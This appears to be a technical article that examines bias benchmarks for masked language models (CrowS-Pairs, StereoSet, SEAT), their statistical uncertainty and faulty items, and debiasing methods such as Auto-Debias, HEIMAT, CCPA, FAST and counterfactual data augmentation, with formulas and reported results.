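The same BERT model scored 63.1 on StereoSet's gender items with the original formula and 49.8 on the same items with AUL. Kaneko and Bollegala argue that the older formulas overestimate bias, and they found that AUL agreed better with human ratings of the CrowS-Pairs sentences. However, the raters judged whether a pair of sentences expressed a bias, not whether BERT has one.

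### Why 50 is the target, and who else hits it

Researchers take 50 as the ideal score because a model without stereotypes should not systematically favour the stereotyped sentence. However, Kaneko and Bollegala's data show that other factors can also affect the score. They compared the likelihoods of the CrowS-Pairs sentences with every token hidden, so that a preference could reflect little more than how common the words were. RoBERTa preferred the stereotyped sentence in 65% of the pairs where that sentence named the advantaged group, and in 37% of those where it named the disadvantaged group. Weighted by the number of pairs, this gives a score of about 41. The original CrowS-Pairs formula avoids most of this problem because it never scores the group words. For formulas that do score them, such as the one Meade and colleagues used, 50 may not be the neutral point.

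Very different models can also score 50. One might give both sentences in every pair nearly the same probability. Another might give a much higher probability to the stereotype in half of the pairs and to the anti-stereotype in the rest. A third might have lost its ability to model English during debiasing and choose at random. Nangia and colleagues distinguish the first two by the size of the gaps between the paired sentences' scores, which should cluster around zero in an unbiased model. The third would have a low language-modelling score on StereoSet.

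Researchers usually use GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, to check whether debiasing has damaged a model. GLUE has nine English tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, classifying the sentiment of a review, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers fine-tune the model on each task before and after debiasing and compare the results. But fine-tuning can repair or bypass damage that would still affect the bias scores. Meade and colleagues found that debiasing had little effect on such tasks but tended to make models worse at predicting words. They warn that this makes lower scores on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs hard to interpret. A model with stable GLUE results is still useful for classification, but its bias score may have fallen because its completions got worse.

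### How much of a difference is chance

The gender part of CrowS-Pairs has 262 pairs. If we treat them as a random sample of the pairs that crowdworkers might have written, the standard error of a score near 50% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{262}} \approx 0.031$$

or about 3 percentage points. Smaller categories are less precise:

| Part of CrowS-Pairs | Pairs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
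| All | 1,508 | 1.3 |
| Race | 516 | 2.2 |
| Gender | 262 | 3.1 |
| Religion | 105 | 4.9 |
| Disability | 60 | 6.5 |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of a score, so the interval for BERT's gender score of 58.0 runs from about 52 to 64. RoBERTa's gender score of 57.3 is practically the same as BERT's. If two scores came from separate samples of 262 pairs, the standard error of their difference would be $\sqrt{2} \times 3.1 = 4.4$ points. A drop of 9 points, like the one Guo and colleagues reported for ALBERT, would then be about two standard errors, which is barely distinguishable from chance.

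In practice, researchers test the original and the debiased model on the same pairs, which allows a more precise comparison. Pairs on which both models have the same preference cancel out, and only those that switch matter. If $c$ of the $n$ pairs switch away from the stereotype and $b$ switch towards it, then

$$\text{change} = \frac{b - c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

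Here are two invented cases with the same drop in the score:

| Switched away | Switched towards | Change (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | −5.0 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 47 | −5.0 | 3.9 |

The first drop is more than three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The second is only slightly more than one standard error. McNemar's test, which Kaneko and Bollegala used to compare prediction accuracies, is based on these two counts. Readers can't calculate it from the scores before and after debiasing alone.

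Both methods probably understate the uncertainty because they treat the pairs as independent. For example, the name "Jamal", which Nangia and colleagues used in their instructions to crowdworkers, appears 17 times in the data. Both methods also leave out variation between training runs with different random seeds.

### Faulty items

More pairs would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't fix badly written ones. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) audited tests of this kind. According to *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021), the audit found ambiguities, unstated assumptions and flawed data in StereoSet, and data quality problems in CrowS-Pairs too.

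Some of the faults appear in the examples that Nangia and colleagues print. One pair contrasts people "from the Middle East" with people "from the Canada", and the grammatical mistake makes the second sentence less probable regardless of what the model associates with Canadians. A pair about disability contrasts "mentally ill people" with "white people", so it compares a disability with a race. Another 23 pairs, such as "Women are not hunters" and "Men are hunters", don't isolate the stereotype. In one pair, a rider called either DeShawn or Hunter reacts to members of the Ku Klux Klan, and Nangia and colleagues acknowledge that a model might reasonably predict more alarm from DeShawn.

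The CrowS-Pairs researchers also had new crowdworkers check 100 items from their own dataset and 100 from StereoSet, a rival. The workers judged 80% of the CrowS-Pairs items and 62% of the StereoSet items valid. Even the researchers' figure for their own test leaves a fifth of its items in doubt. If those items produced random preferences, they would pull every score towards 50, so a true score of 62.5 on the valid items would appear as 60. Systematic faults, such as a grammatical mistake that always falls in the same kind of sentence, could push scores in either direction.

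### Whether the tests agree

Two tests of the same bias should give similar results even if each has some faulty items, but different versions of SEAT did not when Delobelle and colleagues compared them. The researchers drew 20 random sets of ten occupations and measured the gender bias of each set with several templates that were supposed to add no meaning. The correlations between templates were very weak and sometimes negative, even for "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there".

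The correlations may be weak because random sets of ten occupations don't differ much in bias, which would make even good tests correlate weakly. That can't be the whole explanation, because the templates agreed better when Delobelle and colleagues used the vector of the inserted word instead of the one at the start of the input. They recommend avoiding vector-based tests where possible and using measures such as DisCo or Kurita and colleagues' score, along with tests on real tasks. They also compared whole tests across five models and found uneven agreement, but with so few models, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

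*Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics* (Felkner, Lim and May, 2025) removed one source of disagreement by testing the same stereotypes, taken from a survey of LGBTQ+ people, in two ways. The first test uses the CrowS-Pairs formula. The second uses textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model fine-tuned for this task should not infer either "James is a danger to children" or its opposite from "James is queer". The simplest entailment score is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotyped inference a higher probability for "queer" than for "heterosexual".

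The table shows some of the results before and after debiasing by further training on social media posts from the community:

| Model | Token probability, before | after | Entailment, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 74.5 | 41.1 | 62.5 | 51.4 |
| BERT large | 64.1 | 43.2 | 69.4 | 65.5 |
| RoBERTa base | 69.2 | 54.3 | 73.5 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa large | 71.1 | 58.5 | 72.6 | 65.4 |

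The large BERT's token probability score went from a clear bias to an over-correction. Its entailment score hardly changed, and the base-size RoBERTa's entailment score got worse. Felkner and colleagues tried eight ways of turning the entailment probabilities into a score, and none explained more than 33% of the variation in the token probability scores across 18 versions of BERT and RoBERTa.

Entailment isn't clearly the better measure. Only five of the 28 pairings of the eight entailment scores had an $R^2$ above 0.5, so these scores mostly didn't agree with each other either. Felkner and colleagues also fine-tuned each model only once, after debiasing, so the two tests were run on different parameters. Still, the low agreement between the tests shows that a good result on one can't replace running the other. Felkner and colleagues recommend using both, along with tests on the intended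 task.

### Preferences that contradict each other

A study from October 2026 found a problem within single items. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, rewrote stereotypes with the opposite attribute and compared the groups again. These are the average log probabilities per token that Llama-3.1-8B gave to two attributes:

| Group | "good at math" | "bad at math" |
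|---|---|---|
| Boys | −3.15 | −3.26 |
| Girls | −2.82 | −2.78 |

CrowS-Pairs compares groups, so here it compares the entries in each column. The model seems to associate girls with being good at maths in the first column and with being bad at it in the second. The most likely explanation is that any remark about maths ability is more probable after "girls" in this model. StereoSet compares attributes along a row, and it would normally include only one of the two rows.

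Stepanova and colleagues propose using all four numbers. If $x_g$ is the value for the original attribute after group $g$, $y_g$ is the value for its opposite, and $g'$ is the other group, their first score is

$$B = (x_g - x_{g'}) - (y_g - y_{g'})$$

For boys this is −0.33 − (−0.48) = 0.15. The positive sign means the model links being good at maths more with boys than with girls, the reverse of what the original pair suggested. Li and colleagues use the same logic to correct for negated questions in UnQover, though Stepanova and colleagues avoid plain negation where they can.

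Their second score ignores the direction of a bias so that opposite biases don't cancel in an average. They convert each group's two values into probabilities that add up to one, then compute the mutual information between the group and the attribute. With equally weighted groups, this is the JSD in bits over a list of two completions, which makes it a small version of the quantity that Auto-Debias minimises. The example has a tiny bias of about 0.001 bits out of a possible 1.

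Across nine left-to-right models and four languages, between 17% and 30% of the stereotypes produced contradictory preferences. The rate may be different for masked language models, but CrowS-Pairs compares groups in the same way, so it has no safeguard against these contradictions. When Stepanova and colleagues tested the new scores by splitting the paraphrases of each stereotype into random halves, the correlation between the two rankings of stereotypes was between 0.6 and 0.7, which they call only moderately robust.

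### What a single score can support

The main argument for these tests is that they examine the model that many systems share. Nangia and colleagues want to find bias at the source instead of separately in every application. Nadeem and colleagues add that when a model is tested on a task, its bias is hard to separate from the bias in the task's training data. The tests are also quick, which matters to a developer choosing between several models. Researchers still use them for these reasons. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) uses StereoSet because it measures language ability alongside bias. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) counts the closely matched sentences of CrowS-Pairs as a major strength, although short, isolated sentences can't reveal biases that build up over a longer text.

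There is good evidence that the probabilities contain real information. Stepanova and colleagues compared models' probabilities with human judgements of everyday concepts, such as whether an oven is hot or cold, and the probabilities separated the opposites well. Nangia and colleagues found that BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT scored above 50 in all nine categories of CrowS-Pairs. BERT's overall score was eight standard errors above 50, and random faults in the items would have lowered it.

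A score like that shows only that a model rates the stereotyped sentence as more likely in over half of these pairs, using this formula. It isn't enough to rank two models a few points apart or to predict how a model will behave in a task. A score near 50 shows even less, and Nangia and colleagues strongly caution against treating one as proof that a model is free of bias. The evidence that bias really fell is much stronger if the paper also reports how many pairs switched in each direction, if the language-modelling score did not fall much, and if a second bias test changed in the same direction. Tests can disagree even for well-known methods such as Auto-Debias, which gets conflicting scores on race.

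## Training the model to give every group the same completions

Auto-Debias searches for prompts on which the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is large, then trains the model's parameters to make it small on those same prompts. Guo and colleagues call the training objective both an equalising loss and a distribution alignment loss. "Alignment" here means only that the model's distribution over completions should match across groups, whereas in writing about AI safety it usually concerns a system's goals or values.

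### One training step

The group words come in matched sets, such as "he" and "she". If $p_i^{(k)}$ is the model's distribution over the attribute words when prompt $x$ contains group word $i$ of set $k$, the loss for that prompt is

$$L(x) = \sum_k \mathrm{JSD}\left(p_1^{(k)}, \dots, p_m^{(k)}\right)$$

and the total loss is the average over the 500 prompts from the search. The loss compares "he" with "she" and "father" with "mother", but never "he" with "father". The model can therefore keep treating parents differently from other adults.

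A training step goes like this:

1. Take a prompt, such as "professional domestic ___", and put each group word in front of it.
2. Run the model on every version and read off the probabilities of the attribute words.
3. Compute the JSD for each set of group words and add up the results.
4. Work out how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, and move all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it.

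To see what the last step does to the completions, we can write the JSD as the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the groups:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_i H(p_i), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

Differentiating with respect to one group's probability for one word gives

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{JSD}}{\partial p_i(v)} = \frac{1}{m} \log \frac{p_i(v)}{\bar{p}(v)}$$

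which is positive when the group gets the word more often than average. These probabilities come from the model's scores, so we also need the derivative with respect to the score $s_i(v)$:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{JSD}}{\partial s_i(v)} = \frac{1}{m}\, p_i(v) \left[ \log \frac{p_i(v)}{\bar{p}(v)} - \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \bar{p}) \right]$$

In the earlier example, "manager" and "receptionist" have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 after "he", and 0.3 and 0.7 after "she". The derivative for "manager" is 0.095 after "he" and −0.110 after "she". Subtracting each word's derivatives from its scores lowers the probability of "manager" from 0.80 to 0.77 after "he" and raises it from 0.30 to 0.35 after "she". The JSD drops from 0.13 to 0.09. With more steps, the probability of "manager" settles at about 0.58 after both pronouns.

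In a real model, the scores can't move separately because they all depend on the same parameters. Each training step also changes the model's predictions for other words and sentences, so training on 500 ungrammatical strings can change its predictions for ordinary sentences and can make those predictions worse.

### What the loss leaves free

The loss depends only on differences between groups, so it is zero whenever the groups get the same completions, whatever those completions are:

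| "Manager" and "receptionist" after "he" | The same after "she" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.01 and 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.0001 each, with "the" at 0.9998 | 0.0001 each, with "the" at 0.9998 | 0 |

In the second row, the model has extended the stereotype about women to men. In the third, its completions no longer make sense. The loss does not favour the first row over the other two, because no term compares the new predictions with the original ones.

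The model stays near its starting point because it gets little training. Guo and colleagues train for one epoch, a single pass through the prompts, with a learning rate of 0.00001. They found that more steps, prompts and group words could bring the SEAT score very close to zero, but would weaken the model's language ability.

The model can also lower the loss by relying less on the group word everywhere, including in sentences where it is good evidence for the masked word. *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with statements such as "My mom gives birth to me", which GPT-4 wrote and people checked. It measured how often a debiased BERT made the same prediction as the original. Auto-Debias kept 58% of the predictions about gender and 50% of those about race, the lowest figures of the methods compared. Almost all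 of the gender scores are multiples of 1/48, so the gender test probably has only 48 statements, which gives the 58% a standard error of about 7 points. The next-lowest methods kept 67%, so the ranking is uncertain, but Auto-Debias clearly lost facts.

The list of group words for race makes this worse. Guo and colleagues match "black" with "white", but four of their ten pairs match Africa with America or Europe. Training on those pairs pushes the model to complete sentences about different continents the same way, which has little to do with how it treats people.

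### What Auto-Debias achieved

Guo and colleagues trained each model five times and reported averages. These are the results for gender, where the ideal is 0 on SEAT and 50 on CrowS-Pairs:

| Model | SEAT before | SEAT after | CrowS-Pairs before | CrowS-Pairs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.35 | 0.14 | 57.6 | 54.9 |
| ALBERT | 0.28 | 0.18 | 56.9 | 47.9 |
| RoBERTa | 0.67 | 0.20 | 55.0 | 49.8 |

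Each SEAT figure is an average of six tests, and the improvement was uneven across them. For BERT, the average for the two tests on career and family fell from 0.30 to 0.06, and the average for the two on science and art fell from 0.52 to 0.11. The average for the two on mathematics and art stayed at about 0.25. Most of RoBERTa's improvement came from one test, which measures how strongly names are linked to career and family. Its score fell from 1.61 to 0.16. BERT's final score of 0.14 is nearly the same as the 0.15 that Guo and colleagues list for FairFil, a 2021 method that adjusts the model's sentence vectors.

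BERT's drop on CrowS-Pairs amounts to about seven of the 262 gender pairs. That drop would be 2.7 standard errors if only seven pairs switched, all away from the stereotype, but about one standard error if 29 switched away and 22 switched towards it. Averaging five training runs reduces the noise from training, but not from having so few pairs. RoBERTa's overall score of 49.8 is close to the ideal of 50, but it combines 53.5 on the stereotype sentences with 44.1 on the anti-stereotype sentences.

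ALBERT's nine-point drop is an over-correction on sentences about disadvantaged groups, where its score fell to 43.6. Moving past parity on the searched prompts would raise the JSD again, which the loss penalizes, so the over-correction must come from applying the change to other sentences. Suppose the log ratio between two groups' probabilities for a word is 3 on the searched prompts and 1 on ordinary sentences. If training lowers it by 3 everywhere, the searched prompts reach parity and the ordinary sentences end up at −2. Training on the most extreme prompts makes this overshoot more likely.

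On GLUE, most scores changed by no more than 0.02. The main exception was RoBERTa's score for judging whether sentences are grammatical, which fell from 0.52 to 0.46. Guo and colleagues suggest that using prompts to change the distribution of words may affect what the model has learned about grammar. However, BERT's score on the same task fell by only 0.01.

### Conflicting results from other researchers

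For race, Guo and colleagues used only SEAT. BERT's average fell from 0.23 to 0.18, although one of the five tests got worse, and ALBERT's fell from 0.46 to 0.17. Later papers that compare Auto-Debias with their own methods give a very different picture of BERT:

| Source | SEAT, race | CrowS-Pairs, race | StereoSet language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 0.23 → 0.18 | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues | – | 62.3 → 65.8 | 84.2 → 83.9 |
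| Lan and colleagues | 0.72 → 0.66 | 58.1 → 65.1 | – |
| Gandhi and colleagues | 0.77 after | 47.5 after | 63.7 after |

Auto-Debias appears to make BERT much more biased on race in Lan and colleagues' results, but their "before" score of 58.1 probably comes from a different formula than their "after" score. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (2021) gives BERT the same race score and an overall score of 60.5, which matches the overall score that the creators of CrowS-Pairs got with their own formula. Lan and colleagues' race scores for six other debiasing methods are identical to those in *FineDeb* (Saravanan, Mullick and colleagues, 2023), which gives 62.3 for the original BERT. Saravanan and colleagues scored the pairs with code from Meade and colleagues, who compare the probabilities of the masked group words.

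If Lan and colleagues' result for Auto-Debias is also on that scale, the score rose by 2.7 points (14 of the 516 race pairs) instead of 6.9 points (36 pairs). A 2.7-point rise would be close to the 3.5-point rise that Chen and colleagues found. Most likely, Auto-Debias, trained lightly enough to preserve BERT's language ability, did not reduce the CrowS-Pairs race score and may have raised it slightly.

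Gandhi and colleagues' version of the model had lost most of its language ability. Its language score was 63.7, not far above the 50 that guessing would give. Longer training would explain both this score and their apparently much better result of 47.5 on CrowS-Pairs, since a model that chooses almost at random also scores about 50 on that test.

The gender result is also hard to reproduce. In *Prompt Tuning Pushes Farther, Contrastive Learning Pulls Closer*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) ran Guo and colleagues' released code and found that BERT's average SEAT score rose from 0.62 to 0.67. Lan and colleagues list the same two numbers to three decimal places, so their table is probably not a separate confirmation. The individual tests agree better than the averages. The association of names with career and family fell from 0.93 to 0.37 in the new run, much as it did in the original experiment.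 The mathematics scores, which had not improved in the original experiment, got much worse.

### HEIMAT: readable prompts without word lists

HEIMAT, which Lan and colleagues published in August 2026, keeps the idea of minimising the JSD but replaces the search for prompts. It also does without lists of group words and attribute words, because the model being debiased supplies the group words itself. The method has five steps:

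1. DeepSeek-Chat, a chat model, writes 20,000 readable sentences from six templates. Each one describes a person and leaves a blank for the group. One example is about a truck driver with two decades of experience and ends with "this person's gender is widely described as ___".
2. The model fills in the blank, and the program keeps the five most probable words. "Male" might be one of them.
3. The program puts each of these words into seven further prompts, such as "The opposite word to male is ___" and "The synonym of word male is ___". The answers form a list of related group words.
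4. The program puts each group word from the list into the original sentence and moves the blank to part of the description, such as the job. This produces a set of sentences that differ only in the group word.
5. Training lowers the JSD between the model's predictions for the sentences in each set.

The loss is the same divergence as in Auto-Debias, with one distribution for each sentence in the set, but it covers the whole vocabulary instead of a list of attribute words. A few words may still account for most of it. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the JSD between a chat model's predictions with and without information about the user's identity. In the high-divergence cases that the researchers inspected, 20 tokens from a vocabulary of at least 33,000 accounted for more than 90% of the divergence. Most were the beginnings of words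 associated with the identity, not function words. If BERT behaves similarly, a loss over the whole vocabulary would concentrate on relevant words without needing a list of them.

HEIMAT's automation may leave small groups out of the training data, because a model's five most probable words for a group will tend to be common ones. The prompts for synonyms and opposites may also return words that don't name a group. Equalising the whole vocabulary removes factual differences along with stereotypes, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate the two. They give the example that Christians are more likely than members of other religions to appear in churches.

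#### Results on trained and untrained groups

Lan and colleagues trained BERT on gender and race. Its SEAT score fell from 0.62 to 0.18 for gender and from 0.72 to 0.24 for race, and its StereoSet score fell from 60.3 to 52.7 for gender and from 57.0 to 53.7 for race. Its average on GLUE barely changed, at 79.1 compared with 79.2. They also measured the CrowS-Pairs score for seven kinds of bias that were not part of the training:

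| CrowS-Pairs category | Part of training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Yes | 58.0 | 50.0 |
| Race | Yes | 58.1 | 47.5 |
| Religion | No | 71.4 | 43.8 |
| Sexual orientation | No | 67.9 | 45.2 |
| Socioeconomic status | No | 59.9 | 54.1 |
| Physical appearance | No | 63.5 | 58.7 |
| Disability | No | 61.7 | 58.3 |
| Nationality | No | 62.9 | 64.2 |
| Age | No | 55.2 | 63.2 |

Scores for five of the seven untrained categories moved closer to 50, and two moved away. The change for religion is about 29 of 105 pairs, too many to attribute to chance if both scores use the same formula. The rise for age is only about seven pairs. Results for the other English models were mixed too. Scores for four of ALBERT's seven untrained categories and six of TinyBERT's moved closer to 50, but TinyBERT's score for sexual orientation rose from 47.6 to 65.5.

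Lan and colleagues conclude that different biases are probably connected inside the model, so reducing one also reduces others. But the model may simply have become worse at telling sentences apart, which would pull most scores towards 50. The language-modelling part of StereoSet could help separate these explanations, but Lan and colleagues report only the stereotype part. GLUE is less informative, because fine-tuning for each task can repair damage to the model.

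The gender score of exactly 50.0 also depends on when training stopped. BERT's overall CrowS-Pairs score was 57.6 after training with 5,000 of the original prompts, 57.0 with 10,000, 54.3 with 15,000 and 51.9 with 20,000. The overall score was still falling at the end, and the race score had already fallen below 50.

HEIMAT worked less well on some models, even for the groups used in training. ALBERT's race score moved slightly away from parity, from 51.4 to 53.5. CamemBERT, a French relative of RoBERTa, went from 53.0 to 41.7 on race, so the training replaced a small bias with a larger one in the opposite direction. Llama-2, a decoder, improved on both gender (60.3 to 54.1) and race (67.6 to 55.6).

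### CCPA: matching vectors instead of completions

Li, Du and colleagues' method, CCPA, also makes groups diverge before bringing them together, but it compares them by the vectors that represent whole sentences, not by the completions. The researchers took 10,510 sentences from sources such as film reviews, Wikipedia and Reddit, and paired each with a copy in which they had swapped the gendered words.

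The first stage leaves BERT unchanged and trains a small network to produce a prompt of three to nine vectors. These vectors need not correspond to any words, so they can be adjusted gradually instead of being chosen from a vocabulary. The network is trained to find the prompt that makes the two sentences in each pair least similar, with a penalty for prompts that move the sentence vectors outside their normal range.

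The second stage fixes the prompt and trains BERT to make the pairs similar again, using a contrastive loss. If $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the vectors of a sentence and its swapped copy, and $n$ is the number of pairs in a batch, the loss is

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\exp\left(\cos(z_i, z_i')\right)}{\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\left(\cos(z_i, z_j)\right)}$$

The paper prints the formula without the minus sign and maximises it. The numerator rewards similarity within a pair, and the denominator penalises similarity between different sentences. That penalty addresses part of the problem with the equalising loss. If BERT gave every sentence the same vector, the JSD between completions would be zero, its best possible value. The contrastive loss would also be zero, but with 32 pairs per batch, as in the experiment, it falls to −0.95 if the vectors match within each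 pair and are at right angles otherwise. A model that no longer distinguishes sentences therefore has a higher contrastive loss than one that ignores only gender.

For BERT, CCPA lowered the average gender SEAT score from 0.62 to 0.25 and the CrowS-Pairs score from 57.9 to 51.6, while the StereoSet language score stayed at about 84. These CrowS-Pairs scores are multiples of 1/159, so the test probably left out the gender pairs that start from an anti-stereotype. The scores therefore aren't comparable with those of Guo and colleagues.

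Li, Du and colleagues also repeated the training without the first stage. The SEAT score then fell only to 0.35, and the CrowS-Pairs score rose to 60.4. This is some of the best evidence that training on deliberately difficult prompts helps, although these prompts were learned vectors, not the ungrammatical strings that Auto-Debias uses.

### How much language ability equality has to cost

Like Guo and colleagues, Saravanan and colleagues describe a trade-off between fairness and language ability. Their method, FineDeb, brought BERT's StereoSet score on race from 57.0 to 50.8 but cut its language score from 84 to 75. They argue that this trade-off can be worthwhile when a person reviews the output, because people notice mistakes more easily than biases. That makes sense for product descriptions, one of their examples, but it is less relevant to most encoders, which classify or search text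 in the background without anyone checking each result.

Some cost is unavoidable. Suppose that $p_1, \dots, p_m$ are the actual proportions of words in the training text and the groups are equally common. A model that reproduces these proportions gets the lowest possible average penalty. If the model must instead give every group the same distribution $q$, its average penalty rises by

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, q)$$

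The increase in loss is smallest when $q$ is the average distribution $\bar{p}$, where it equals the JSD. Identical completions for every group on a blank therefore raise the loss by at least the divergence that we want to remove. In the example with "manager" and "receptionist", the minimum increase is 0.13 nats, equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct word by about 12%. On sentences that don't mention a group, the minimum increase is zero.

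Treating groups alike doesn't require the larger losses in these experiments, because a model can do so without ever giving an unrelated word such as "fish" a higher probability than a relevant one. When StereoSet's language score falls from 84 to 64, nearly all of the drop is damage that better training could avoid.

### Anchoring the model

Researchers can prevent much of this damage by adding a term to the loss that keeps the model close to ordinary language or to its original predictions. CCPA adds BERT's usual training task, predicting hidden words, on the same gender-swapped sentences:

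$$L = L_{\text{con}} + \beta\, L_{\text{mask}}$$

Chen and colleagues compare the edited model with the original one directly. Their method, FAST, leaves BERT's own parameters alone and trains a small network attached to one layer. Its loss is

$$L = L_{\text{bias}} + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{original}} \,\|\, p_{\text{edited}}) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p'_{\text{original}} \,\|\, p'_{\text{edited}})$$

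where $L_{\text{bias}}$ is the average gap between the probabilities of a stereotype and its counterpart. The first KL term covers the prompts that express the stereotypes, and the second covers simple prompts such as "Mom is ___".

Both papers report what happens without the main anchor. The original BERT has a language score of 84.2:

| Method | Bias test | Bias score without anchor | Bias score with anchor | Language score without anchor | Language score with anchor |
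|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCPA | CrowS-Pairs | 47.2 | 51.6 | 79.3 | 84.4 |
| CCPA without its first stage | CrowS-Pairs | 34.6 | 60.4 | 61.9 | 81.3 |
| FAST | StereoSet | 50.0 | 51.2 | 58.5 | 86.3 |

Without its first anchor, FAST produces a model with an almost perfect bias score, but the model has lost most of its ability to recognise a sensible word. It also keeps only 44% of the original model's predictions on the factual statements about gender, compared with 96% with the anchor. The bias score alone would favour this damaged version. Removing the second anchor has much less effect and leaves the language score at 86.9.

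An anchor can also preserve the bias. Predicting hidden words in ordinary text teaches the model the associations in that text, which is why CCPA swaps the gendered words first. Keeping the model close to its old predictions also keeps it close to the old stereotypes, so the anchor's weight matters. But when Chen and colleagues made the main anchor four times as strong, the stereotype score moved from 51.2 to 52.5, so a wide range of weights worked. *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023) chooses such settings using the model's loss on gender-balanced or otherwise balanced text, which is a rough measure of both debiasing and language ability. It then repeats the training with four more random seeds because the bias scores are sensitive to the seed.

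The more recent *Beyond Model Weights* (October 2026) fine-tunes diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked positions over several steps. From the start, it adds the JSD to the usual training objective as a penalty with an adjustable weight. The penalty equalises the probabilities of the group words themselves, not of the words that describe the groups. This could push a rare group word towards the probability of a common one, so the researchers compare only words that are about equally frequent in a large collection of web text.

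Auto-Debias and HEIMAT could get an anchor from a small change to their loss. Before training, one would record the original model's average distribution across the groups, $\bar{p}_0$, for each prompt. Training would then minimise

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{KL}(\bar{p}_0 \,\|\, p_i)$$

over the whole vocabulary. This is zero only when every group gets the original average, which is also the cheapest form of equality if the original model matches the text. Men and women would both get "manager" with a probability of 0.55, and giving everyone "receptionist" would incur a heavy penalty. But the new loss would still erase factual differences on any prompt in the training set. For "he is ___" and "she is ___", it would raise the probability of "pregnant" for men to the average of the two. Prompts like these need the opposite treatment, with a separate KL term that keeps each group's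 original predictions.

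## Other ways to reduce bias in an encoder

Auto-Debias and HEIMAT retrain a model's parameters with an equalising loss. Other methods change the training text, the training objective or the vectors the model computes, or train a small part added to the model. A newer method, GRADIEND, calculates a change to the weights from the model's gradients.

### Swapping group words in the training text

In counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), a program finds sentences containing group words in a corpus such as Wikipedia and adds copies with those words swapped. In an example from Meade and colleagues, "the doctor went to the room and he grabbed the syringe" gets a copy with "she". Developers then continue pretraining the model on the enlarged corpus.

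Suppose the corpus has 100 sentences that begin "The woman worked as a" and 100 that begin "The man worked as a", and "nurse" comes next in 17 of the first and 2 of the second. After CDA adds the swapped copies, each group has 200 sentences, 19 of them with "nurse". The average penalty is then lowest when the model gives "nurse" a probability of 9.5% for both groups. CDA therefore pushes the model towards the average of the two groups without any special loss. It also shrinks factual differences, such as the one on "pregnant".

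Bad swaps introduce new errors. If only listed pronouns and nouns are swapped, names stay the same, so "Alice explained the vision as best she could", adapted from *GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025), is copied as "Alice explained the vision as best he could". Swapping names as well requires a list of names, many of which are ambiguous. Drechsel and Herbold started with the 1,697 most common first names in official data from four English-speaking countries. They dropped 299 of these, either because both men and women have the name (Skyler) or because it has another meaning (April, Florence, Christian).

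Grammar also makes it harder to swap gendered words. "Her" should become "his" in "her book" but "him" in "I saw her", so the program has to work out the structure of the sentence. In French, changing the nurse in "l'infirmière est contente" to a man means changing the adjective as well. Meade and colleagues warn that many of the methods they tested can't reduce gender bias in languages with grammatical gender.

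Words for race and religion are often part of fixed expressions, so swapping them can cause errors. Two examples come from Drechsel and Herbold, who built swaps from Meade and colleagues' word lists. In one, the swap changes the cathedrals of the Roman Catholic Church in Switzerland to those of a Roman Catholic synagogue or mosque. In the other, it renames the Asian Sudoku Championship after another continent but leaves the abbreviation ASC unchanged.

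### Removing a direction from the vectors

SentDebias, INLP (iterative nullspace projection) and LEACE leave the model's parameters as they are. They change the vectors that the model produces by removing the part that carries information about the group. If $g$ is a direction of length 1 that separates the groups, the new version of a vector $v$ is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot g)\, g$$

In a two-dimensional example, a sentence with "he" has the vector (1, 2), and its copy with "she" has (3, 3.5). Dividing their difference, (2, 1.5), by its length, 2.5, gives $g$ = (0.8, 0.6). The "he" vector has a component of 0.8 + 1.2 = 2 along $g$, and subtracting 2 × (0.8, 0.6) leaves (−0.6, 0.8). The "she" vector has a component of 4.5, and subtracting 4.5 × (0.8, 0.6) also leaves (−0.6, 0.8), so the two sentences now have the same vector.

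Every other vector also loses its component along $g$. A sentence at (3, 1) that mentions no gender moves to (0.6, −0.8). If $g$ also helped the model distinguish, say, formal from informal writing, the model has lost some of that ability.

The three methods find the direction in different ways. SentDebias collects natural sentences that contain group words and makes a copy of each with the group words swapped. It then uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which the sentence vectors vary most, and removes the first few.

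INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the group from the vector, then removes the directions the classifier used. For gender, Meade and colleagues trained it to sort Wikipedia sentences by whether they contained male words, female words or neither. The classifier's direction usually isn't exactly the one along which the groups' averages differ, so some information about the group remains. INLP therefore trains a new classifier on the resulting vectors and repeats the process. Drechsel and Herbold used 80 rounds, which can remove 80 or more of the 768 dimensions in the base-size BERT.

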